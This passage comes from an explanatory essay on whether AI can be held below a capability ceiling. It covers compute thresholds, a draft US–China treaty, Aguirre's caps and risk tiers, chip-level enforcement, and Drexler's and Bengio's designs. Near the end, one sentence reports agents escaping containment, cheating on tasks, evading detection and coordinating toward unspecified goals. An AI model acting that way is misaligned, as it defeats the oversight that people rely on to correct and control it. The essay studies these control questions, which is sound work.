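# Capability ceilings for AI: can useful systems be kept below a set level of power?

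## What a capability ceiling is and what it would have to do

A capability ceiling is a rule that an AI system may not exceed a stated level of ability, or of some quantity that stands in for ability. Most people who propose one want to keep the benefits of powerful AI, such as systems that design proteins or write software, while ruling out superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive domains. The difference is easy to describe, but it is much harder for a regulator to decide which side of the line a particular model between these extremes falls on, in a way that the developer, a rival company and a foreign government can all check.

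### From weights to working systems

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in a network that turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Training software sets these numbers by repeatedly feeding the network examples, scoring its output and adjusting the weights slightly to improve the score. In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay in favour of forbidding superintelligence, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) stresses that engineers choose how the output is scored but understand little of how the finished weights achieve a good score. Because no line of code specifies how capable a model is, people have to infer its capability from what went into the training or from how the model behaves.

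Developers train a model in stages. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they first pretrain it on billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is not yet refined for use. Developers then refine it in post-training. They may fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset, such as a collection of radiological images. They may also use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program can confirm as correct. The report finds that since January 2025, gains in ability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use.

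People rarely use a bare model. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat window, web access and filters. A scaffold is software that gives a model tools, memory and the means to act in steps, and a better scaffold can get more out of the same model. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download, run and change its parameters. Developers can also train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which used its R1 reasoning model to fine-tune another model, V3, for a reported $10,000 or so. A ceiling that covers only the model as released therefore misses much of the capability that can be added later.

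Autonomy is the extent to which a system pursues a goal by its own actions, without a person directing or approving each step. Generality is the range of different tasks it can do or can quickly learn. A chess program can beat every human and still have almost no generality. Aguirre treats autonomy, generality and intelligence as separate properties, and uses "tool AI" for systems in which at least one of the three is not high.

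Generality is hard to define. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, tried to measure it by scoring models on ten human mental abilities, each worth ten points. GPT-5 got 57 out of 100, with full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories. Models have since improved, but this unevenness matters for anyone drafting a limit, because two systems with the same total could differ in the skill that worries people. Even the protein designer is hard to classify. A model trained to predict the shapes of biological molecules would probably count as narrow under Aguirre's description. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists one such model, AlphaFold 3, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt models of this kind to other tasks, such as designing small ring-shaped proteins.

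### Counting the computation

Since ability is hard to read off a model, many proposals limit something easier to count. The usual choice is training compute, which Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, define as the total number of operations a computer performs to train a model. It is a total, like the distance a car has driven, and should not be confused with a chip's speed in operations per second. For large language models a rule of thumb gives a good estimate:

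training compute (FLOP) ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and a token is a word or a piece of one. The six has a simple origin. To process one token, the network uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much work, which adds four. (Some models switch on only part of the network for each token, and then only the active parameters count.)

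Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at its full rated speed performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. At that rate, the Llama run would take about 200,000 chip-weeks, or ten weeks on 20,000 chips. In practice, chips run well below their rated speed, so a run of that size would take longer.

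The figure puts Llama 3.1 above the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and below the 10²⁶ at which US Executive Order 14110, since revoked, required reports to the government. Neither threshold is a ceiling, because a company that crosses it takes on duties but can continue. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, separates these "regulated" thresholds from "strict" ones, above which training would be illegal. Four of the eight proposals specify a strict limit on training compute, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Two of the four would have banned Llama 3.1, and the other two would have let Meta train it under licence or monitoring.

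Even this simple count depends on which stages of development are included. The EU's law counts the compute used for pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute when they wrote, and 14% in the largest case that they knew of. But they also cite estimates that improvements after pretraining can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. So although including the later stages usually adds little to the count, those stages can account for a large part of a system's ability.

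### Ability and its stand-ins, rules and their enforcement

Training compute is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the ability one wants to limit. Ability itself does not determine the harm people fear, since a modest system may do more damage than a very able one. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes capability as an imperfect proxy for risk and compute as a worse one, whose great advantage is that it is relatively easy to measure.

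Proxies can also become less accurate over time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives the example of pretraining compute. Early rules relied on it, but reinforcement learning and the computing power spent while a model runs later became more important to results. A developer can now get a better answer from the same weights by letting them work longer on a problem, which does not change the amount of training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing compute rules and found that they all attach their duties to training rather than use.

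Specifying a ceiling and enforcing it are separate tasks. Specifying it means writing it so that two honest people with all the facts would agree on whether a system breaks it. Enforcing it means getting those facts and stopping the system if it does. "No more than 10²⁵ FLOP" is about as clear as a rule can be, but it is hard to enforce. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the jurisdictions it examined all rely on figures that companies report about themselves. None had an independent technical means of checking those figures, or of finding out whether a developer had left a training run undeclared or used distillation to stay under the limit. "No superintelligence" names what people fear, but it is poorly specified. An inspector could have full access to the weights and the data centre and still not know what result would count as a violation.

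A ceiling needs a more accurate measure than a reporting rule does. Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as a first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look, and say that compute alone should generally not determine which safeguards a model needs. If a filter catches a harmless model, the developer has to do some paperwork and testing, whereas a ban would prevent everyone from using the model. A ban that misses a dangerous model fails at its only purpose. Evidence that compute works well as a trigger for scrutiny is therefore weaker evidence that it would work as a limit.

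### Bostrom's doubts

The idea of holding AI below a level of ability is older than today's models. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed "stunting". According to his definition, as reproduced by Kaindl and Ferdigg (2019) in *Superintelligence Safety*, this means constraining a system's cognitive capabilities or its ability to affect key internal processes. John Danaher's summary of the chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies gives slow hardware, a small memory and data from a single field such as peptide chemistry as examples. Bostrom had doubts about stunting because a system stunted too much is just another piece of dumb software, while one stunted too little may overcome the handicap, perhaps by working out far more from its narrow data than anyone expected. He also described tripwires that would shut a system down if regular tests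 showed it nearing some level of ability. These are the closest ancestor of the ceilings now proposed, but he expected developers to lose patience with them. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, recalls a further reservation, that a radically stunted system leaves some other system to set off the intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever better machines. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, compares such methods to slowing down research, which helps while people look for something better, though it allows that a limited AI might help to bring about a more stable situation. Bostrom also had doubts about building AI as a "tool", software that simply does what its programmers told it to do. In a passage quoted in a 2020 blog summary of *Superintelligence*, he calls this "not so straightforward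 if the product being created is a powerful general intelligence", and he notes that ordinary software very often fails to do what its programmers intended.

### Four tests for a proposed ceiling

Bostrom's doubts and the features that Heim and Koessler look for in a regulatory metric suggest four questions about any ceiling. Can someone measure the quantity it limits before a system exceeds the limit? Does that quantity track how dangerous the system is? Does the limit still hold after someone modifies the system? And can systems below it still be useful?

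Early measurement matters more for a capability ceiling than for most regulation. According to Danaher's account for the IEET, Bostrom held that any method of control must be in place before a system becomes superintelligent, because it may be impossible to constrain afterwards. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins. Tests of ability need a model to test, so they can give warning no earlier than partway through training, and only if ability rises slowly enough between tests.

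The measure used to set a ceiling can overstate or understate the danger. Heim and Koessler accept that some models with high training compute may pose little risk and some with low compute a great deal. Scores on broad tests have the same weakness. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that a system trained on certain kinds of data might be dangerous in one area and still do poorly on general benchmarks. Luuk doubts that ability is the right target at all. He argues that an AI agent can affect the world by discovering things through intelligence, by applying existing know-how, or by using the access and authority people have given it, and that a limit on intelligence restricts only the first of these. In his simulation of agents searching for useful discoveries, a highly intelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one in a purely digital setting, but only 2.8 times as fast when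 some steps needed outside authorisation. This is a reason to limit access as well as ability, but a weak reason to give up on limiting ability, because lower intelligence substantially delayed progress in every scenario he ran. He also presents the simulation as an illustration of his model of agents, and it uses no data from deployed systems.

A ceiling would have to hold up when people modify models, which they do routinely. They fine-tune models, build new scaffolds for them, distil them and, when the weights are open, share altered copies. Heim and Koessler consider compute a hard measure to cheat on, because a developer who uses less of it generally gets a weaker model. They add that this holds for a given architecture and training algorithm, and they regard improvements in algorithms as gradual progress, not evasion. Gradual progress is probably acceptable for a reporting threshold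 that officials can revise every few years, but a permanent ban has to cope with the accumulated effect.

How much a ceiling permits determines whether anyone would accept it. This is also the question most specific to ceilings, since a reporting threshold forbids nothing. Choosing the number raises Bostrom's dilemma about stunting again. The strictest published cap is 10²⁴ FLOP, and Llama 3.1 was trained with 38 times that much, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If drug discovery or reliable software engineering needs a model trained with at least as much compute as Llama 3.1, that cap would forbid those uses along with superintelligence. A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would allow a training run 26 times as large as Llama 3.1's, but whoever set it would have to be confident that no training method could produce the system they meant to forbid within that limit.

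## The case for limiting computing power

People who argue for a cap on computing power do not usually claim that it is the ideal thing to limit. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write that they would prefer to limit what a trained system can do, but that nobody can confidently predict this before training. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and think that superintelligence built with anything like current methods could lead to human extinction, so in their view a test that needs a finished model may come too late. A limit on training compute avoids this problem because a developer can calculate the total before the run starts.

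Compute is also hard to hide. In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, Aguirre (2023) compares large amounts of it to enriched uranium, because both are scarce, expensive and very difficult to produce. A data centre full of specialised chips cannot cross a border in seconds at almost no cost, as software can. He adds that training compute has tracked the ability of general-purpose systems well, and that auditors could count it with little ambiguity once good accounting rules exist.

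Few companies can make the hardware. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the lithography machines needed to print those processors, and two or three firms dominate the market for the fast memory used with them. A government that wants to know who could train a frontier model can start with a short list of suppliers. The list may grow, since China is building its own supply chain.

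### The draft agreement of November 2025

Scher and colleagues wrote their proposal as a treaty led by the United States and China. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI with such superhuman cognitive performance that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This definition is based on destructive power, whereas the usual one concerns performance across nearly all cognitive domains. No inspector could apply the treaty's definition to a model on a server, so the draft has the parties presume that a developer who breaks the numerical limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, which means that in practice the prohibition depends on those limits.

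Article IV bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires no permission for runs below 10²². Between those limits, a developer must give the treaty's technical body all the training code, access to the data and an estimate of the total compute before training a model. American and Chinese inspectors must be at the facility to check that the code uses only methods on an approved list, and either side can refuse approval. The technical body can ask for copies of the model during training, and can pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities.

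Scher and colleagues propose a stricter limit on post-training, the further training of a finished model, to cover models that already exist. By their count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. They accept that a treaty could not stop people from running these models, so they would instead ban post-training that uses more than 10²³ FLOP.

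The main limit is slightly below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses, since nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system. They also wanted a margin in case methods improve. As a precedent for a numerical cap, they cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The comparison makes compute limits look slightly better than they are, because kilotons measure the explosion itself, while FLOP measure the computation used to train a model rather than its capabilities.

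The draft also limits hardware, because an outsider cannot see how many operations a company has performed. Its unit is the H100-equivalent, the speed of one Nvidia H100 chip. Any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents must be in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists.

How long would a forbidden run take on the largest cluster that nobody monitors? Scher and colleagues assume that the chips use 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster and less precise than the usual 16-bit kind, and that they reach half their rated speed. Each H100 then performs about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second:

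16 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

10²⁴ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or two years

The same arithmetic gives times for other amounts of compute:

| Training run | FLOP | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Start of monitoring | 10²² | 7.3 days |
| Limit on post-training | 10²³ | 73 days |
| Limit on training | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 76 years |
| Aguirre's proposed cap | 10²⁷ | 2,000 years |

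Two years is a long time to spend secretly training a model weaker than those already available, so the two limits support each other fairly well for new models. The limit on post-training is much easier to break. Someone with a downloaded model and 16 H100s could exceed it in about ten weeks without owning hardware that the treaty requires them to declare. Ten such clusters working together could also reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 73 days. To prevent this, the draft treats chips networked for a joint task as one cluster, wherever they are, and restricts research on training across scattered sites.

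Small clusters would be hard to find. Scher and colleagues think that a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to find and that one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. They admit that enforcing a limit of 16 chips would be challenging. It would depend more on sales records, police work and whistleblowers than on satellites. They also want to restrict much research on training methods, since better methods would let developers build more capable systems with the same compute.

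The draft lets people keep using existing models. With 2025 methods, training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished one, so inspectors could fit a data centre with cables that are fast enough to run models but too slow to train them. This works as long as the permitted models are safe to run. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously seem able to do much research that would advance superintelligence. If that changed, they wrote, governments would have to control the use of models as well as their training, which would require more invasive measures. Models are considerably stronger now, so there is less reason for a treaty signed today to rely on training limits alone.

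### Aguirre's two caps

In *Keep the Future Human*, the 2025 expansion of his earlier essay, Aguirre proposes a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP on the total compute that goes into any AI output, and another of 10²⁰ FLOP per second on the speed at which a system runs. The first cap was above every model that existed when he wrote. It is a thousand times as high as the training cap in the draft treaty, which Scher and colleagues set below the frontier to leave a margin. Both proposals are meant to prevent superintelligence, so a gap this large shows how little anyone knows about where the danger begins.

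Aguirre's cap left the industry little room to grow. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a developer starting from Grok 4 would reach the cap of 10²⁷ FLOP in about five months. A run of that size would still need at least 200,000 chips, according to an estimate by an Epoch AI researcher interviewed in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

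Aguirre counts compute more broadly than most. A fine-tuned model's total includes the compute used to train the model it started from, and a distilled model's total includes the compute used to train the stronger model. In principle, this would stop developers from using distillation to stay under a limit. But a developer that distils a rival's model often can't know how much compute the rival used. Earlier compute also stops counting once a person has made a "significant change" to the material, and someone would have to decide what counts as significant. A broader count depends more on such judgements, which a compute limit was supposed to avoid.

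Aguirre's argument for the cap on running speed is that people cannot meaningfully supervise a system that works dramatically faster than they do. In the 2023 essay, he estimated that a model like GPT-4 needs between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ FLOP per second to process text about as fast as a person. A speed limit also covers systems that gain ability by computing for longer when they answer, which a limit on training alone would miss.

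The proposed cap of 10²⁰ FLOP per second is generous, however. It equals the rated speed of about 100,000 H100s, enough to run between 10,000 and 100,000 copies of such a model at a human pace. People could not follow the work of so many copies. The cap makes more sense as a limit on cluster size. The largest cluster allowed to run one system could perform 10²⁷ operations, the most allowed for training a model, in about 116 days.

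Aguirre thinks a cap is unlikely to stop dangerous general AI unless it is quite low. He therefore treats the caps as a backstop against superintelligence and relies on liability and licensing for weaker systems.

### Enforcing a limit through the chips

A law could require companies to report their compute honestly, but rival governments would want more assurance than that. Proponents hope to build much of the enforcement into the hardware.

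Under the draft agreement, each country would first have 120 days to register its large clusters, listing the location, type and number of the chips and their serial numbers where available. It would update the list at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Monitors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared data centre. A broken chip would count as working until officials had certified its destruction.

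A register records where chips are supposed to be, and inspectors then need to check that they are there. In Aguirre's scheme, each chip contains a secret cryptographic key that its owner cannot read. A trusted station sends the chip a message, the chip signs it with the key and sends it back, and the station measures the delay. A signal can travel at most 300 kilometres in a millisecond, the distance light covers in that time. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because the signal travels both ways. A slow network can only make a chip seem farther away than it is. Several stations can narrow down the location. A smuggler can still disconnect the chip, in which case the inspectors learn only that it is missing.

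Location checks do not reveal what a chip is computing. To limit the size of a training run, Aguirre would have the hardware restrict each chip to connecting only with other chips on a list. Training a large model requires very fast links among thousands of chips, so a chip that can connect to only a few others is of little use for that purpose.

Licences that expire would then limit how much computing an approved cluster can do. An authority, which Aguirre calls a governor, would permit a set number of operations, and the chips would stop after completing them until they received a new signed permission. A cluster of about 1,000 H100s, running at 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, would use up a licence for 10²³ FLOP in a little over a day. The governor would shut down a forbidden run by not renewing its licence. The hardware could also require signatures from several governors, so that neither the United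 States nor China could license a run alone.

Aguirre argues that the relevant chips already have the hardware features needed for a first version of these controls, and points out that Apple can lock stolen phones remotely. Scher and colleagues are more cautious, and think current technology probably has security flaws that would let owners bypass remote monitoring. Drawing on a 2024 estimate by other researchers, they wrote in November 2025 that controls able to withstand a capable state cheating in secret were two to five years away, although less secure versions could be ready within months. Until then, they would rely on inspectors, cameras and measurements of power use, or have the chips switched off.

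Location checks are the furthest along. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, found that checks based on signal delay look feasible and fairly cheap to add through software, and would work better alongside a central register. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes methods that governments could introduce in about a year. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that the tool could indicate which country chips are in, but that Nvidia would not say whether it could prevent smuggling. US officials have also used a cruder method, hiding tracking devices in some chip shipments, according to a Reuters report cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control*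 (2025).

The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would make some form of checking compulsory. The version a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the government up to a year to require security mechanisms on advanced chips sent abroad. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), these mechanisms could be inspections, statements by companies or signals from the chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that they could do the tracking.

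Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the bill would require only "periodic" audits, which might give a cheating company time to move its chips before the auditors arrive. Congress was still negotiating the bill in November as part of the annual defence package. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that on 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed a group of chip measures for that package.

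Even if the bill passes, it will provide only a small part of what a ceiling needs. It covers exported chips, so it would not apply to most American data centres, and it is designed to locate chips without showing what they are being used for. Allow-lists and expiring licences for AI chips still exist only as designs. The politics are also awkward, because the United States is developing chip tracking to keep chips away from China, which would have to help run the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose. In July, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that the Chinese government objected to Congress's plan to put three such measures into the defence bill.

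*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, despite export controls. If every chip were as fast as an H100 and someone connected them all, they could perform 10²⁴ operations in under forty minutes and 10²⁷ in less than a month, though they are probably scattered among many buyers. The smuggling weakens the argument that chips are easy to control because they are bulky and few companies make them. It does not show that the compulsory register in the draft agreement would fail, because no such register existed at the time.

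### Compute thresholds already in law

Existing laws use compute thresholds to impose duties on developers rather than to stop them from training larger models. The EU requires providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP to evaluate them and deal with the risks. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose safety and reporting duties on developers above 10²⁶ FLOP.

Heim and Koessler defend compute as a first filter for laws of this kind. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) likewise calls the thresholds "simple and clean, albeit imprecise", and says they are meant to select models in advance for tests, reports and monitoring. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* praises the EU for using compute mainly in this way, but argues that compute thresholds cannot replace thresholds for capability or risk. None of these works shows that compute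 is accurate enough to determine by itself which models nobody may build, and critics such as Sara Hooker doubt that it tracks risk well enough even for a filter.

Growth in the number of large models also affects reporting laws and bans differently. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identified Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP in its data. It projected about 30 notable models above that threshold by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80 across its scenarios, and more than 200 by 2030. If a reporting law catches too many models, legislators can raise its threshold and lose only some reports, but raising a ban's threshold would allow the systems that the ban was meant to prevent.

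### Whether narrow systems stay below the caps

Supporters of a cap argue that it would sacrifice little, because the most useful specialised systems need far less compute than general ones. Aguirre's example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which he says used a hundred-thousandth of the compute of GPT-4. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so AlphaFold would have used about 2 × 10²⁰. Sixteen H100s could do this in under four hours, and the draft agreement would not require anyone to report it. Even if AlphaFold used ten times as much compute as he says, it would still be below the ban's threshold by a factor of 500.

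But AlphaFold is a favourable example, because some other specialised models exceed the draft's limit. The company EvolutionaryScale reported using 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train ESM3, a model that designs proteins, which is just over the limit. Evo 2, a model of DNA from the Arc Institute, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code. By the usual rule of thumb, its training took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than twice the limit. Under Aguirre's cap, the developers of both models could have used several hundred times as much compute.

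His higher cap, 10²⁷ FLOP, also leaves room for general systems. He expects that developers working under a cap might spend half their compute on general training and half on making a model superhuman in a narrower field. Half of 10²⁷ is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is as much as xAI used for Grok 4, and no general model is publicly known to have used more. A cap of 10²⁵ would permit ESM3 and Evo 2 but not a general model of that size.

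Scher and colleagues set a lower limit, 10²⁴ FLOP, but allow exceptions for specialised models. The technical body they propose could approve larger training runs for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, if its director considers them safe and neither the United States nor China vetoes the decision. Protein and DNA models might qualify, although some of the same biological knowledge could help someone make a weapon. Officials would have to judge what such a model could do, and how people might use it, before anyone had trained it.

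## The case for limiting scope and autonomy

A compute cap applies equally to a protein model and a general-purpose agent that took the same number of operations to train. For systems short of superintelligence, Aguirre focuses instead on the kind of system a developer is building. He argues that the most acute risks come from combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence in one system. A system that lacks one of the three can be very strong in the others without posing the same danger. Writing in March 2025, he thought only humans combined all three.

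Limits on an AI system's generality, autonomy and capability each protect people in a different way. A narrow system, such as a chess program, can produce surprising results but rarely acts outside its field. A passive system only supplies information, so a person can refuse each step. A weak system makes mistakes that experts can catch. A system with none of these limits offers none of these protections, because it can choose its own steps in almost any field, and do so better than the people supervising it.

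### Aguirre's risk tiers

Aguirre gives regulators a test for each property. Autonomy is strong if a system can carry out long tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight, or if people can easily make it do so. Generality is strong if the system has a wide scope, does tasks it wasn't deliberately trained to do, and can learn new ones. Intelligence is strong if the system matches human experts at the tasks it does best and, for a general system, across a broad range of tasks.

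The number of strong properties determines the tier. A system strong in none faces no requirements. A system strong in one may need a safety case, a documented argument that it is safe enough for its intended use, before release. If two are strong, the developer must register the system before training it, and must have independent audits and a safety case before releasing it. If all three are strong, a national authority must approve a safety plan before training starts, and the finished system needs a kill switch that nobody can remove and a safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk of major harm. Only the top tier, for models that also exceed one of his compute caps, is prohibited.

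The three-way definition therefore determines how much a developer has to prove. It forbids nothing by itself, but the demands on a system strong in all three respects could amount to a ban. Aguirre defines a guarantee as a number for the probability of failure and a reason to believe that number, as engineers provide for other safety-critical machines. In 2025, he wrote that people could prove such guarantees only for quite short programs and simple properties, though he expected AI to help extend the method.

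He would back the tiers with liability law. Anyone who built or ran a system strong in all three would have to pay for the harm it did, even without proof that they had been careless. They could escape this strict liability by showing that the system is weak, narrow or passive. To count as passive, it must have very little ability to act alone "even under modest modification".

The scheme can place a system in too low a tier when one strong property is enough to do harm. Aguirre concedes in a footnote that an expert virology system should probably go in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive. A user could supply the autonomy it lacks. Counting properties therefore makes more sense for preventing loss of control than for preventing misuse.

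Tool AI, as Aguirre uses the term, lacks at least one of autonomy, generality and high capability. His least worrying examples are strong in only one. A bidding bot at an auction is autonomous, a small language model is general, and AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is highly capable. But he also counts some general, highly capable composite systems as tools, provided that people make the key decisions and that any parts acting alone come with guarantees. An inspector would have to judge how well people control such a system, which is harder than checking that it lacks a property.

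### Three current systems

Aguirre's own examples are easy to place. GPT-4 is strong only in generality and AlphaFold only in intelligence. MuZero, a DeepMind program that masters games without knowing the rules beforehand, is strong in both. Applying his tests to three systems in use today takes more judgement:

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Strong properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
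| AlphaFold 3 | Weak | Weak, on Aguirre's view | Strong | One |
| Waymo's driverless taxis | Strong | Weak | Depends on who counts as an expert driver | One or two |
| Anthropic's Claude | Depends on the software around it | Strong | Strong | Two or three |

Even AlphaFold 3 is hard to classify. If regulators treated it as general-purpose, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* does, it would move up a tier, and its developer would have to register it and arrange audits.

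The test for intelligence is hard to apply to Waymo's taxis because it compares them with human experts. The cars probably pass if an expert driver means a careful motorist with a clean record, but probably fail if it means a racing driver. The legal duties therefore depend on how "expert" is defined, even though the danger to pedestrians is the same under either definition.

Claude is the most important case because it represents all the leading general models. It is well ahead of o3, an OpenAI model that Aguirre already counted as strong in intelligence. Aguirre's test for autonomy includes systems that people can easily make autonomous, and developers routinely give Claude tools and let it work alone. A regulator who looked only at a plain chat window, where Claude just answers, would call it passive. If regulators also consider how developers use these models, the test puts every leading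 general model in the tier that requires approval before training.

GPT-4 fell outside this tier even though people had built agents around it, such as AutoGPT. Aguirre explains that general systems like GPT-4 had stayed tool-like largely because they were not competent enough to handle complex actions. Its successors gained autonomy as they improved. He admits in another footnote that pushing hard on one of the three properties tends to raise the others, and that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that people can't turn into an agent.

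Later events support the footnote. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio described agents that had escaped containment to cheat on assigned tasks, tried to avoid detection and coordinated toward goals nobody had specified. A developer who wants a strong general model without autonomy has to keep autonomy out deliberately. Aguirre briefly suggests training models that plan badly, or "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do, and others have worked out designs in more detail.

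### Many services in place of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expects advanced AI to be a large collection of services, and objects to the usual picture of a single mind pursuing a goal. Sotala (2020) defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time.

Drexler's main example is translation. A translation system takes in one text, produces another and is finished. It might translate better with a superhuman knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but that knowledge gives it no reason to plan anything beyond the text. He argues that optimising the system for both quality and efficiency will push it to spend all its computation on translating. Even a very intelligent system with such a short task does not need to preserve itself or acquire resources.

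Drexler applies the same reasoning to AI research. This research consists of tasks such as searching for better network designs or testing a finished system. If AI can eventually automate every human task, it can automate these too. Progress could then speed up greatly without any system rewriting itself, because one set of stable tools would build the next. If the services include developing new services, Drexler thinks a self-modifying general agent would add little, so the incentive to build one is remarkably small.

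Drexler's model limits the scope of each AI service, but it is not a capability ceiling in the usual sense, because he expects the services together to reach superintelligent ability across nearly all tasks. A law against superintelligence might have to forbid the whole collection even if every part were safe. Drexler also warns that services could help people build dangerous agents and could empower bad actors, and he says that the conditions for keeping agent-like behaviour from emerging in the collection need further study.

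His forecast about incentives looks weaker now, because companies have put great effort into general agents that need little supervision. This is what we would expect if the essayist Gwern Branwen is right that competition turns tools into agents. Commercial agents alone do not refute the forecast, since he counted stable agents with bounded tasks as services. But the components have not stayed narrow either. One language model can translate a contract and then write the code for a cyberattack, so the surrounding software has to restrict a translation service built on it to translation.

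An earlier proposal would put the boundary inside the model. Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, starts from a difficult case, in which AI can already improve AI, nobody understands the resulting systems and people will use them anyway. He imagines a procedure that takes one AI and has it rewrite another to do better on some measure:

Improve(AI that does the work, AI to be rewritten, measure) → new AI

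Repeatedly optimizing for intelligence leads to the runaway growth that people fear. Drexler would instead ask for the smallest system that can still learn. He calls this distillation, though not in the usual sense. Facts take up space and a good learner can acquire them later, so the smaller system should keep its ability to learn but lose most of its knowledge. For instance, it would not know its users' vocabulary, because it could not deduce from logic or mathematics whether they speak Chinese or Klingon.

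People would then teach copies of this learner one subject each. They might teach one copy what it needs to design hypersonic aircraft, but not language or politics. They could also restore a copy to its saved state after every task, so that it accumulated no knowledge of the outside world. Linked specialists could solve broader problems, and one of them could translate and filter messages to human users.

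Of all these designs, this one comes closest to setting a ceiling on what an individual system can know. Drexler himself acknowledges that it may be extraordinarily hard to judge how much a strong learner could infer from samples of everyday knowledge, and that safe components can add up to a risky system. A newer problem is that today's language models acquire much of their general ability by predicting an enormous range of text, so they gain the knowledge Drexler wanted to withhold along with the ability to pick up new tasks.

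### A predictor without goals

Bengio and colleagues would keep the knowledge and remove the goals. They proposed "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) as a non-agentic alternative to the systems that companies are building. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out its central component formally. The Predictor receives a context x and a statement y, and estimates how probable y is:

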